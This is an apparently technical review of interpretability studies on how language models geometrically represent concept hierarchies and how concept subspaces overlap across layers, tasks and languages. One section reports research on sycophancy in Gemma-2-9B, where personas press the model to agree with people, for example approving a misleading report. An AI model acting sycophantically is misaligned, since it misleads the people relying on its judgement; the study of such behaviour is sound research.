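WordNet is a database that arranges English words by meaning, so that "dog" falls under both "mammal" and "animal". Park and colleagues used the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that have at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction that separates the category's words from other words and along which the category's words vary little. They repeated the noun analysis on LLaMA-3-8B and got similar results.

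The researchers first tested whether the vectors exist. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and measured the position of the other 30% along it, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. Held-out members scored close to 1 for most categories, and random words scored close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, held-out members also scored close to 0. This is good evidence that the output vectors of words in a taxonomic category share a common component.

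Next they computed the cosine between each parent vector and the step from parent to child. It was close to 0 for nouns and verbs, as predicted, but not when they used centring without whitening. The theory doesn't cover that case, but the studies of truth and refusal mostly measured ordinary angles between activations, which limits what the near-zero cosines imply for them.

The test covers only the output layer, where each token has one fixed unembedding vector, whatever text it appears in. It therefore can't show whether a taxonomy keeps its subspace across layers or contexts. It also covers only single-token words, which excludes most names of people and places. Park and colleagues say that their whitening method works only for the final layer, and they leave the geometry of the internal layers as an open question.

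### What random words would give

The orthogonality result comes with three controls. The first replaces the parent with a randomly chosen category, and the cosine moves far from 0. The second shuffles the unembedding vectors but keeps the same lists of words, and the cosine stays near 0. The third also shuffles the vectors but estimates each category from its own random 70% of words, and the cosine falls to about −0.2.

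A short calculation explains all three. Suppose the word vectors are independent and random, each with length 1, so that in many dimensions their dot products with one another are about 0. Let the parent p be the average of n words and the child c the average of m of those same words. Then

p · p = n × (1/n²) = 1/n

p · c = m × (1/n) × (1/m) = 1/n

p · (c − p) = 1/n − 1/n = 0

Park and colleagues derive in an appendix that the predicted orthogonality holds automatically even for words with no meaning. Their estimates come from discriminant analysis rather than plain averages, but they describe the two as similar.

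If the child's words lie outside the parent, p·c is 0 and p·(c − p) is −1/n. Dividing by the lengths of p and c − p, which are √(1/n) and √(1/n + 1/m), gives a cosine of −√(m/(n + m)). With independent 70% samples, the expected dot product of parent and child is still 1/n, but the parent's squared length rises to 1/(0.7n), so the cosine is slightly negative.

| Words used for the two averages | Expected cosine | n = 100, m = 20 | n = 100, m = 50 |
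|---|---|---|---|
| Child's words all inside the parent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent 70% samples of nested sets | −0.3/√(n/m − 0.4) | −0.14 | −0.24 |
| Child's words all outside the parent | −√(m/(n + m)) | −0.41 | −0.58 |

The random-parent control makes the theory look better than it should because it breaks the nesting. Subtracting a parent from an unrelated child leaves a vector that points away from the parent, so the cosine between that vector and the parent is strongly negative (−0.71 when parent and child are perpendicular and of equal length). The shuffled control that keeps the nesting gives 0, the same as the real words, so the result on the full word lists is no evidence for the theory.

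If several child concepts divide up the parent's words, the parent's average vector p is the average of the children's average vectors c, weighted by the number of words in each child. The dot products p·(c − p), weighted the same way, then sum to exactly 0 for any vectors, random or not. Only the spread of the individual values around 0 could count for or against the theory.

The 70% control is the informative one because the real words stayed near 0 while the shuffled words fell to −0.2. An average of shuffled words is only sampling noise, so drawing different samples for parent and child makes them look partly unrelated. An average of real animal words consists mostly of a component that animals share, which any sample recovers. The test on held-out words already implied this. The control adds that mammals differ from other animals mostly in directions orthogonal to the animal direction,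 rather than by lying further along it.

Even this success is modest, because in 2,048 dimensions almost any offset that a subcategory adds will be nearly perpendicular to the parent vector. A harder test would check the theory's claim that "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog". People regard some animals as more typical than others. If the model's output vectors reflect that, held-out mammals, birds and insects would lie at different distances along the animal direction, contrary to the theory.

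### Nonsense categories

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran Park and colleagues' code on categories that should not show the predicted geometry. One set grouped emotion words under headings such as joy and sadness, and another had five nonsense categories of around a hundred unrelated objects each. Both produced plots much like those for animals, with clusters at right angles. The nonsense categories also formed the simplex (a triangle or tetrahedron with one category at each corner) that Park and colleagues had presented for kinds of animal. An untrained, random unembedding matrix produced the same patterns. They concluded that Park and colleagues' findings are a trivial consequence of whitening and high dimension.

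Their explanation uses a toy vocabulary of six letters. If whitening makes all six vectors perpendicular, the orthogonality relations hold even for invented categories, such as "blegg" (a, b and c) and "lant" (a alone), provided each category is represented by the average of its words. The example as written uses the sum, and the first relation then fails, because the dot product of "blegg" with the step from "blegg" to "lant" is 1 − 3 = −2. With averages it is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, and averages also match Park and colleagues' rule for the length of a vector. The corrected argument depends on the categories being nested as much as on high dimension.

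Nonsense categories look convincing in the plots because the plots show the same words that defined the categories. Whitened vectors have an average squared length of 2,048 in Gemma-2B. In a category of 100 random words, each member's own contribution to the average places it about √(2048/100) = 4.5 units along the category's direction, while other words scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. New members of a nonsense category would also scatter around 0, so this objection applies to the plots but not to the test on held-out words.

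The same problem affects an intervention that Park and colleagues report as support. They added the difference between two parent vectors, scaled to length 1, and computed the change in log-odds between words.

| Vector added | Change between the two parents' words | Change between two child categories |
|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | −0.06 ± 1.22 (mammal to reptile) |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | 0.38 ± 1.54 (crystal to food) |
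| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | −0.15 ± 1.14 (athlete to player) |

These vectors came from the full word lists, including the words in the middle column. In that column, two nonsense categories of 100 words each would show a change of about √(2 × 2048/100) = 6.4, but only 2.9 with 500 words each. A random direction of length 1 would also leave the average gap between mammals and reptiles nearly unchanged, with a spread of about 1.4 across pairs, so the last column does not establish selective control. A proper test would use words that were held out when estimating the vectors.

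Park's team replied in the comments on an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. They pointed out that the plot of joy against sadness never used an estimated vector for joy. When they estimated both vectors, the cosine was 0.22 between sadness and joy, and 0.68 between sadness and the difference between sadness and joy. Two orthogonal vectors of equal length would give 0.71 for the second comparison, so 0.68 is about what we would expect for categories where neither contains the other. They agreed that their first experiments lacked baselines and added the controls described above. The critics called the new shuffling controls much better.

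The two sides still disagreed about whether opposites such as joy and sadness should point in opposite directions. The critics expected them to, but Park's team argued that some contexts make both words more likely, so the cosine between them need not be negative. The critics remained concerned about steering, since a direction that adds joy would not remove sadness. Another commenter drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and found that they also formed simplices, but with the corners closer to the centre than for animals. This fits the calculation, in which random categories produce the shape and real ones add a common component.

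Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, objects to a different part of the theory, its definition of a concept as a set of words. Xiong defines a concept by its attributes, such as having feathers or laying eggs, and assigns each attribute a direction and a threshold. A concept is the region where all its attributes are present. "Eagle" has all the attributes of "bird" and more, so its region lies inside the region for "bird" regardless of the angles between the attribute directions. After the origin is shifted to make the thresholds zero, each region is a cone. A hierarchy can therefore exist in the geometry without orthogonality, and a failed orthogonality test would not show that a model lacks a hierarchy.

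### Taxonomy from word co-occurrence

If the held-out words show that real categories have common components, the next question is where those components come from. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive them from how often words appear near each other. For words i and j, let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that they occur in the same short stretch of text, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their individual probabilities. The association between them is

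M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

The association between two words is 0 when they co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts. In word2vec, the dot product of two words' vectors is close to their association. Nava and Wyart found that the average association falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in WordNet. For a small tree of organisms, the fitted curve is 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × steps). The curve implies cosines of 0.29 for "animal" and "bird" (one step), 0.08 for "bird" and "fish" (two steps), and less than 0.01 for "bird" and "flower" (four steps).

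Most of Park and colleagues' relations follow from this assumption alone, at least in a tree with symmetric branches. "Bird" and "fish" are equally far from "animal", so the difference between their vectors is exactly perpendicular to the vector for "animal". They are also equally far from "plant", so the same difference is perpendicular to the difference between "animal" and "plant". Park and colleagues also predict that a parent is perpendicular to the step to its child. This holds almost exactly for category averages. The only deviation comes from the parent's own word, which has a weight of one over the number of words. The prediction fails for individual word vectors, where the fitted curve gives a cosine of −0.60 between "animal" and the step from "animal" to "bird".

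Nava and Wyart proved that if association is positive and falls with distance in a regular binary tree, the first principal component of the word vectors has the same sign for every word, and later components split the tree from coarse to fine. In the seven-word organism tree, the fitted curve implies that the first component carries 25% of the total, the plant–animal split 20%, and the two finer splits (bird against fish, flower against tree) 13% each.

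The two finer splits have equal strength, so the data don't determine the third and fourth components individually. Any rotation of the two within their plane describes the tree equally well. A researcher who compares the third component between two models or two samples could therefore find a cosine of 0.5 or less even if the plane is identical. Comparing the planes by their principal angles avoids this problem.

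To test the theory, Nava and Wyart sampled binary subtrees of 15 words from WordNet, using only nouns in Gemma's vocabulary with an unambiguous place in the tree. They compared the matrix of dot products between the words' vectors with the matrix that the fitted curve implies. The coarse-to-fine pattern appeared in word2vec across many subtrees, and also in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. Because word2vec has no layers and no context, a geometry that it shares with Gemma can't be evidence of how a language model processes categories. The theory also averages over large differences between individual word pairs, and its quantitative tests cover only small, regular trees. It concerns the same output vectors as Park and colleagues' work.

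### Hierarchies in the middle layers

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) moved the question to activations inside the model and to multi-token names such as "Babe Ruth". They built hierarchies of locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and kept only the relations that a model answered correctly in a multiple-choice test. They studied Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion.

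For each domain and each level of the tree, they approximated the model's computation with a linear map from the activation of a child ("Osaka") at an intermediate layer to the activation of its parent ("Japan") at a later layer. Applying a low-rank inverse of the map to the parent's activation gives a direction that marks the children of that parent. They fitted the maps on some branches of a tree and tested them on others, for example training on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa.

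They scored the directions in two ways. *Accuracy* is how often the direction with the largest dot product belongs to the right parent. *Causality* is how often the model comes to prefer a new parent after the researchers subtract the old parent's direction from the child's activation and add the new parent's. For Llama-3.1-8B, they mainly compared the directions with the simple average of the children's activations.

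| Domain | Accuracy, linear map | Accuracy, average of children | Causality, linear map | Causality, average of children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

Hierarchical relations can be read from the middle layers, and the directions affect the answers. The effect is weaker in Qwen3-14B, where, on a common set of test items, accuracy was 0.58 to 0.90 but causality was only 0.12 to 0.55. The interventions add the same direction at every layer, so their success doesn't show at which layers the direction matters.

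Accuracy and causality both peaked when the inverse map had a rank of 150 to 250, in models with roughly 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions. Sakata and colleagues call this low-dimensional, which it is relative to the model's width, but it is far above the ranks of one to five reported in studies of truth, refusal and sentiment. The ranks are not directly comparable, because one map here covers every parent at a given level, and there can be hundreds.

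When Sakata and colleagues fitted a map on one domain and tested it on another, accuracy stayed fairly high for many pairs, but causality dropped sharply, and for some pairs the interventions almost never worked. Whether domains share a map therefore depends on whether "shared" refers to the readout or the causal effect. Accuracy may transfer partly because the map still receives the parent's own activation from the new domain. Any map that roughly preserves the content of an activation might do fairly well, so the identity map, which changes nothing, would be a good control.

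They measured overlap by taking the input directions to which each map is most sensitive and computing the projector overlap between maps. Overlap was consistently lower between domains than within them. A small overlap between two domains is weak evidence of sharing at rank 200, because random subspaces of that rank in Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions would already overlap at about 0.05, and the concentration of activations in a few dimensions would raise that further. Some of the difference between domains may also come from the wording of the relation, since Osaka is *part of* Japan but an owl *is a* bird.

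Sakata and colleagues conclude that the hierarchies have similar shapes even though they lie in different subspaces. They compared the shapes with *persistent homology*, which tracks how a cloud of points joins into clusters and loops at larger and larger scales. The method doesn't require matching points between clouds, and its results don't depend on where a cloud lies. The average distance between the results for two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a baseline of nouns from reviews, programming questions and general English text.

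The baseline lacks a taxonomy, but its points were also processed differently. The hierarchy points are directions that were passed through the inverse map, averaged and rescaled to length 1, while the baseline points are activations taken directly from the model. Some of the gap between 1.88 and 4.87 may come from that processing. Randomly reassigning children to parents and repeating the whole procedure would give a fairer null. Sakata and colleagues also did not test Park and colleagues' orthogonality relations, because the whitening method doesn't apply to intermediate layers.

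### The same concepts in different models

The shape comparison tests whether two domains have the same arrangement, and it can also be applied to two models. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, examined 23 base models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They also studied how context moves a concept. For about 1,000 words, they recorded the activation in a neutral sentence ("Thinking of the following concept: …") and in five others that emphasise, for example, the word's sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. The word's *displacement* is the difference between its activation in the neutral sentence and its activation in one of the others.

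At a quarter, half and three quarters of each model's depth, the first principal component explained only 7–15% of the variance in displacements. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that no single direction describes what a context does. But principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, so this figure leaves out any movement the words share. Their other measure of spread, the mean squared angle between a displacement and the average direction, does include it. That was 0.43–0.75 squared radians, or typical angles of about 38–50 degrees. When all displacements are rescaled to length 1, the average direction therefore accounts for at least 25–57% of their squared length on average. A single vector captures a good part of the effect of context, but a large part still varies from word to word.

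The remainder is partly systematic. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less (correlations of −0.22 to −0.32 in four models), and concrete words moved in more uniform directions than abstract ones (−0.21 to −0.41).

Two models have unrelated coordinates, so Hu and colleagues compared their patterns over the same words. Their first measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two models' similarities between all pairs of words. It does not change when either model's space is rotated or rescaled. The second represents displacements in a space with one coordinate per word, finds each model's leading subspace there, and computes the principal angles between the two subspaces. As a null, they shuffled the words of one model 200 times and counted only alignment above a high quantile of the shuffled scores. Shuffling breaks only the correspondence between words, so this null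 is stricter than a comparison with random subspaces.

Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, tended to align more closely with the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B. The correlation between score and alignment was 0.78 for CKA and 0.81 for the subspace measure. The correlations with model size were lower, at 0.31 and 0.67. Five of the 16 models belong to the same Qwen2.5 family as the reference model, so similar training data could account for some of the alignment. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate capability from data quality.

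They also used one model's similarities between words to predict how context would move held-out words in another model, and the predictions were significantly better than the baseline. Hu and colleagues report that word co-occurrence does not account for the alignment, and that scrambling the context destroys it. This is compatible with Nava and Wyart's explanation based on word statistics, because that explanation covers fixed output vectors, while Hu and colleagues measure activations that depend on the surrounding sentence.

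Hu and colleagues compared models at matching relative depths, so their results, like those on the emotion planes, don't show whether a concept keeps its directions from layer to layer.

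## Direct measurements of subspace overlap across layers and tasks

Principal angles measure how closely two subspaces align, which comparisons of shape can't do. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 compute these angles inside language models, but each reports a different summary: the average cosine, the median angle, the smallest angle, or a count of small angles. These summaries can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of subspaces.

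### Four common directions out of sixteen

Suppose two 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional residual stream share exactly four dimensions and are otherwise unrelated. Four of their 16 principal angles are 0°, and the other 12 are close to 90°, as they would be between two random 12-dimensional subspaces.

For random subspaces of rank k in d dimensions, with k much smaller than d, the cosines spread between 0 and about 2√(k/d) and average about 0.85√(k/d). With k = 16 and d = 4,096, √(k/d) is 1/16, so two unrelated subspaces have a mean cosine of 0.05 and a smallest angle of about 83°. With k = 12 the mean is 0.046, so the pair with four common directions has a mean cosine of

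(4 × 1 + 12 × 0.046) / 16 = 0.28

The median angle lies between the eighth and ninth smallest, which both belong to the unrelated 12, so it is about 87°, the same as for two subspaces with nothing in common.

| Two 16-dimensional subspaces | Smallest angle | Mean cosine | Median angle | Projector overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 83° | 0.05 | 87° | 0.004 |
| One common direction | 0° | 0.11 | 87° | 0.07 |
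| Four common directions | 0° | 0.28 | 87° | 0.25 |
| Nine common directions | 0° | 0.58 | 0° | 0.56 |
| All 16 angles at 74° | 74° | 0.28 | 74° | 0.08 |

The smallest angle makes both the pair with four common directions and the pair with one look completely shared, while the median angle makes both look entirely unshared. The median stays near 86° with seven common directions and drops to 0° with nine. The mean cosine reflects partial sharing, but it is 0.28 both for four common directions and for 16 moderately tilted ones. Projector overlap distinguishes those two cases but is ambiguous in others. The safest practice is to publish the whole list of angles.

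### A calculation common to several tasks

*Arithmetic in the Wild* tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses the same subspace for "What month is six months after August?", for similar questions about weekdays and hours, and for plain sums such as 6+8=. The variables in each problem are an input (August), an offset (six) and an output (February). For every task, variable and layer, the study used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a subspace whose contents can be swapped between two prompts with a predictable effect on the answer. The training set had 3,584 pairs of prompts and the test set had 512, and the swaps were always made at the last token. The best subspaces had eight dimensions for months and weekdays and 14 to 16 for hours and sums.

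The researchers then averaged the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces that two tasks use for the same variable. For the output, this average rises around layers 16 to 20, far above the average for 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces. The input and offset subspaces also overlap well above chance just before the feed-forward block of layer 18. That block seems to do the calculation. Swapping the input or the offset before the block works for 93–99% of test pairs in the three calendar and clock tasks, but the success rate for the input month falls by about 80 percentage points after it.

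Overlap rises with depth partly because the last token doesn't yet carry the variable in the early layers. DAS still returns a subspace there, but it is close to arbitrary, so low overlap in those layers doesn't mean that the tasks start out with different representations. Any overlap that involves the input subspaces for plain sums is also less trustworthy, because swaps succeeded for only 62% and 64% of test pairs.

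Interventions provide independent evidence of overlap. When the researchers copied activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, changing only the part inside the combined span of the two tasks' subspaces, the model answered "February". At the best layers, the model converted the copied sum correctly at least 40% of the time on each of the three calendar and clock tasks, and on months it did so about as often as the unmodified model answers correctly. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into a sum, made the model print the expected total, or that total plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never made it more likely to print a month. The researchers could also steer answers about months, weekdays and hours using linear probes trained only on sums, although they had to enlarge the probed components tenfold.

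This is causal transfer, which two perpendicular subspaces can also produce if later layers read both. The overlap measurement also shows that the tasks write the sum along similar directions. The weekday result is less certain than the others. Patching works if Llama numbers Monday as 5, while steering works best if Saturday is 0, and the researchers call this part of their account messy. Choosing the best of several numberings also makes agreement easier to find.

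The tasks share a subspace during only one stage of the computation. A circular arrangement of the months or weekdays appears at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has converted the sum into the task's format. A researcher who compared the tasks only at layer 25 might conclude that they had little in common.

### The same directions at different layers

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) compared subspaces between layers of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They started from sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation from a few entries, called *latents*, in a learned dictionary. Most latents are active on very few tokens, but some, which they call *dense*, are active on more than 10% of tokens.

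For every pair of layers, they took the span of the latents active on more than 20% of tokens and computed the median principal angle between the two spans. Layers 0 to 4 formed one group with low angles between its members, and layers 10 to 22 formed another, but the two groups differed from each other. The last few layers had large angles with all earlier layers. Lowering the threshold to 10% of tokens gave the same groups with less similarity overall.

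A low median is strong evidence here because it requires at least half of the dimensions to line up. It may understate the agreement. Most dense latents come in pairs whose vectors point in nearly opposite directions, so each pair marks one line. Unless one merges the pairs, the small mismatch between the two vectors counts as a second dimension, and these extra dimensions have no obvious reason to agree between layers.

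A high median angle is weaker evidence that subspaces differ, because they can share a few directions without changing the median, like the four common directions in the worked example. Sun and colleagues found latents that track a token's position in the text throughout the model. A few such directions could persist from the first layer to the last. The smallest angles between layer 2 and layer 24 would show whether they do.

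As a control, Sun and colleagues picked 100 random non-dense latents at each layer and found median angles near 90° between these sets. Random 100-dimensional subspaces of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a median angle of about 80°, so the control sets are about as unrelated as random subspaces. But they would look unrelated even if sparse features persisted perfectly across layers. If two layers had identical dictionaries of 16,384 latents, two independent draws of 100 would share 100 × 100 / 16,384 = 0.6 latents on average. The control therefore shows that the dense subspaces overlap more than unrelated ones do, but not that they are more stable than the rest of the dictionary. Testing that would require matching each non-dense latent with its nearest counterpart at the other layer.

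Sun and colleagues checked that the dense subspace is a property of the model rather than of one autoencoder training run. They removed the subspace from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new autoencoder on what remained, and almost no dense latents appeared. When they instead removed the span of an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents still appeared.

This subspace carries several concepts, with latents that track position, parts of speech, the first letter of the next word, and the uncertainty of the model's prediction. Some latents in the middle layers seem to change meaning from one document to another. In one text, a pair at layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model's continuations along such pairs and used another language model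 to judge which member of the pair each continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs that steered best, the judge couldn't decide in 2–5% of cases when its examples came from the same document, but in 53–80% when they came from other documents.

Sun and colleagues can't rule out that these latents have an abstract general meaning that the judge missed. If the first reading is right, though, a direction can persist from layer 10 to layer 22 while the topic it represents changes between documents. Geometric overlap between contexts would then be high, but a probe for any particular topic would fail to transfer.

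### Three kinds of agreement

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, measured overlap between the subspaces for three modes of sycophancy in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B. These modes come from personas that the prompt assigns, unlike the sycophantic lies in the work on truth probes. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate 948 situations in which somebody presses the responder to agree, such as a manager who wants approval for a misleading report. They ran each situation with a warm persona who wants harmony, a charming one who wants approval, an anxious one who wants to avoid conflict, and a balanced baseline. For each situation, they subtracted the baseline's activation at the last token from that of each sycophantic persona. The top 50 principal components of each persona's differences formed its subspace.

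| Pair of personas, layer 18 of 42 | Angles with cosine above 0.9 | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and conflict-avoiding | 17 of 50 | 0.773 |
| Warm and approval-seeking | 13 of 50 | 0.745 |
| Approval-seeking and conflict-avoiding | 8 of 50 | 0.678 |

Jain and colleagues interpret this as a common sycophancy direction, which accounts for about 40% of the variance of the differences, plus weaker directions specific to each mode. They don't report a null baseline for the overlap. The angles between random 50-dimensional subspaces of the model's 3,584-dimensional space would have a mean cosine of 0.10, and practically none would have a cosine above 0.9.

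That comparison flatters the result. Suppose the three personas had nothing in common, and each one only disturbed the activation for a given situation at random, with the covariance Σ that activations usually have. If the baseline's activation also contained a disturbance of this kind, every persona's differences would have the covariance

Cov(persona − baseline) = Σ + Σ = 2Σ

All three personas would then have the same leading components, and their mean cosine would be 1 apart from sampling error. Under this null, a mean cosine of 0.68 to 0.77 is evidence that the modes differ. The truth is probably somewhere between the two nulls, and a fourth persona could help locate it. If a persona unrelated to agreement, such as a poetic one, had a mean cosine of 0.7 with the three, the overlap among the three would be little evidence of anything specific to sycophancy. The anti-sycophantic persona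 that Jain and colleagues used to check the model's answers would be less suitable, because a subspace contains both a direction and its reverse, so a reversed sycophancy direction would count as shared.

They prefer the count of small angles to the mean cosine because, they say, arbitrary rotation within a principal-component subspace can lower the mean. But principal angles don't depend on the basis, so such a rotation changes neither measure. The estimate is unstable because of the cut-off at 50 components. If components 45 to 55 have similar variances, small changes in the data determine which of them are included, and that can lower both measures.

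The closest pair of personas grew more aligned with depth, from 17 small angles between their subspaces at layer 18 to 37 at layer 34. The approval-seeking and conflict-avoiding personas were the least aligned pair at all six layers. Two kinds of refusal also grew more alike in the late layers. The cause may be the same in both cases, since the personas lead to similar replies. A language model asked to pick the persona behind a reply from five options was right 57.8% of the time.

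Despite the overlap, a clustering algorithm sorted the layer 18 activations by persona without error. This is possible because groups can have different averages and still vary along the same directions. The model also doesn't depend on the overlapping directions at layer 18. Jain and colleagues removed 32 directions per persona and measured the effect on the next-token distribution, on a scale from 0 (no more than removing random directions) to 1 (as much as deleting the layer's output). The scores at layer 18 were at most 0.0025, and the highest at any layer was 0.063.

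Jain and colleagues also tested the probes trained on persona data on 80 new situations that create pressure to agree without a persona prompt. At layer 18, the probes were near chance (35% for three options). When they standardised each dataset with its own mean and standard deviation, accuracy was 58% at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22. The cosines between the average directions with and without a persona were only 0.08 to 0.12. So, after standardisation, the probes transfer fairly well between two contexts whose directions look almost unrelated, though each average for the new situations comes from only 20 examples and must be noisy.

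### Quantities within one sum

Of the four studies, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, used the most careful random null and the most permissive summary. They gave two-digit addition and multiplication problems to GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, and read the 4,096-dimensional activations at the final "=" in five layers. Their 108 concepts include the operands, the digits, the carries and simple properties such as parity. For each concept, they averaged the activations for each of its values and kept the leading directions along which these averages differed more than in 99% of 1,000 shuffles of the labels. The subspaces had a median rank of nine and a maximum of 199.

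Two concepts were classed as superposed if the smallest angle between their subspaces was more than 10° below the fifth percentile for 1,000 random pairs of subspaces with the same ranks, with a correction for the number of pairs tested. Between 78% and 91% of concept pairs met this criterion, depending on the model and the task.

At rank nine, the fifth percentile is about 84°, so two concepts qualify if a single direction in one subspace has a cosine of about 0.27 with a direction in the other, even if the remaining eight directions are perpendicular. In the worked example, the pair with one common direction out of 16 would qualify, and the pair with all 16 angles at 74° would narrowly fail. The 78–91% is therefore the share of pairs that overlap in at least one direction, and it gives little information about how much of each subspace they have in common.

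Some of the overlap follows from the definitions. The average activation over even operands is a weighted mean of the averages for operands ending in 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the parity direction lies in the span of the last-digit averages whatever the model does. Nested word categories likewise satisfied a predicted orthogonality automatically. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that dependent concepts account for part of the overlap.

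They also removed the subspaces of related concepts and refitted the original concept's shape (a ribbon or torus in nearly all cases). In 81% of 1,330 cases, the evidence for the shape didn't increase, so they classify the shape as inherited from the related concepts. For the main quantities of written arithmetic, this removed 85–89% of the variance within the concept's own subspace. Unlike the smallest angle, that percentage measures the size of the overlap.

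The share of superposed pairs varied little across layers within each model and task (a standard deviation of at most 0.046), but the causal importance of the subspaces varied widely. In Llama, removing the subspaces for the main addition concepts left accuracy unchanged at layers 4 and 8 and lowered it by 28.3 points at layer 16. Concepts thus overlap about as often where the model doesn't depend on these subspaces as where it does. The output subspaces of the calendar tasks also begin to overlap at layer 16 in Llama, which fits a common calculation in the middle of the network.

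### Languages as contexts

Two older studies treat languages as the contexts. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, looked for a syntactic subspace with a *structural probe*. The probe learns a matrix B such that, for the vectors hᵢ and hⱼ of two words in a sentence,

|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² ≈ number of steps between the two words in the grammatical tree

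In "The dog that I saw barked", for example, "dog" and "barked" are one step apart in the tree, although three words separate them. The directions that B preserves form the syntactic subspace.

Such subspaces recovered tree distances in languages other than English, and Chi and colleagues conclude that they are approximately shared across languages. Stanford AI Lab's *finding crosslingual syntax*, a summary for general readers, reports ten languages and describes the test as zero-shot transfer, in which the probe works on a language it was not trained on. This is a demanding form of readout transfer because the probe has to get a whole set of distances right rather than a yes-or-no label, but each language could still have other syntactic directions of its own.

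Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, compared everything that a language's activations do, without singling out a concept. In XLM-R, a multilingual model, they estimated an *affine* subspace for each of 88 languages. Chang and colleagues built it from the mean activation of the language's tokens and the leading directions of a singular value decomposition, so a token's activation is approximately

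x = μ + Uz

where μ is the language's mean, the columns of U are its leading directions, and z holds the token's coordinates. After they subtracted the means, the languages occupied similar subspaces. They checked this by comparing the subspaces directly and by measuring the effect on the model's predictions. The means themselves differed along axes that stayed relatively stable through the middle layers, and shifting activations from one language's mean to another's was enough to make the model predict words of the second language.

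The difference in means may explain why the sycophancy probes failed on situations without a persona until each dataset's mean was subtracted. A change of context can shift all activations by a constant while leaving the useful directions mostly unchanged. Such a shift doesn't affect comparisons of subspaces, but it can change the predictions of a probe with a fixed threshold.

The result of Chang and colleagues complicates the evidence for shared syntactic subspaces. If activations in all languages vary along similar directions, subspaces for any concept will overlap between languages more than random ones. The overlap for syntax therefore needs to be compared with the overlap for activations in general. Chang and colleagues caution that they may have overestimated the similarity between languages, because 52 of their 88 languages are Indo-European and only two are African. They also tested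 only one model.

### What random subspaces leave out

The recent studies handle the null in different ways. The values for random subspaces in this table follow from the formulas above.

| Study | Rank and width | Summary | Null that the study used | Value for random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Arithmetic in the Wild* | 8–16 of 4,096 | Mean cosine | 1,000 random pairs of rank 16 | 0.04–0.06 |
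| Sun and colleagues | Varies by layer, of 2,304 | Median angle | 100 random non-dense latents per layer | About 80° at rank 100 |
| Jain and colleagues | 50 of 3,584 | Angles with cosine above 0.9; mean cosine | None reported | 0 of 50; 0.10 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Median 9, up to 199, of 4,096 | Smallest angle | 1,000 random pairs of the same ranks | About 85° at rank 9 |

If the activations lay mostly in 50 high-variance dimensions, and two unrelated concepts each occupied a random nine-dimensional subspace of those 50, the smallest angle between the subspaces would be about 45°. This is far below the cut-off of roughly 74° that Kumar and colleagues' criterion sets at this rank, so the criterion would mark the two concepts as superposed.

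Their data suggest that something like this happens. Projecting the activations onto a concept's subspace hardly changed the order of the distances between problems, with a typical rank correlation of 0.99985. Subspaces with a median rank of nine can preserve distances in 4,096 dimensions that well only if they contain the directions along which the activations vary most. If two concepts' subspaces both contain those directions, the smallest angle between them will be small. Kumar and colleagues point out a related limit of their interventions, which is that the random subspaces have the same rank as the subspace they remove but hold much less variance.

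DAS has a weaker version of the problem. *Arithmetic in the Wild* starts the search for each subspace inside the principal components that carry at least 90% of the variance. If 100 components reached that threshold and two tasks with similar prompts shared them, two random 16-dimensional starting subspaces would already have a mean cosine of about 0.34, more than six times the random null. Training then moves the subspaces. The starting rule is the same at every layer, so it can't easily explain why the overlap rises around layers 16 to 20, but it could account for part of the overlap at any one layer. Drawing the random baseline subspaces from the same principal components would remove this uncertainty with little extra work.

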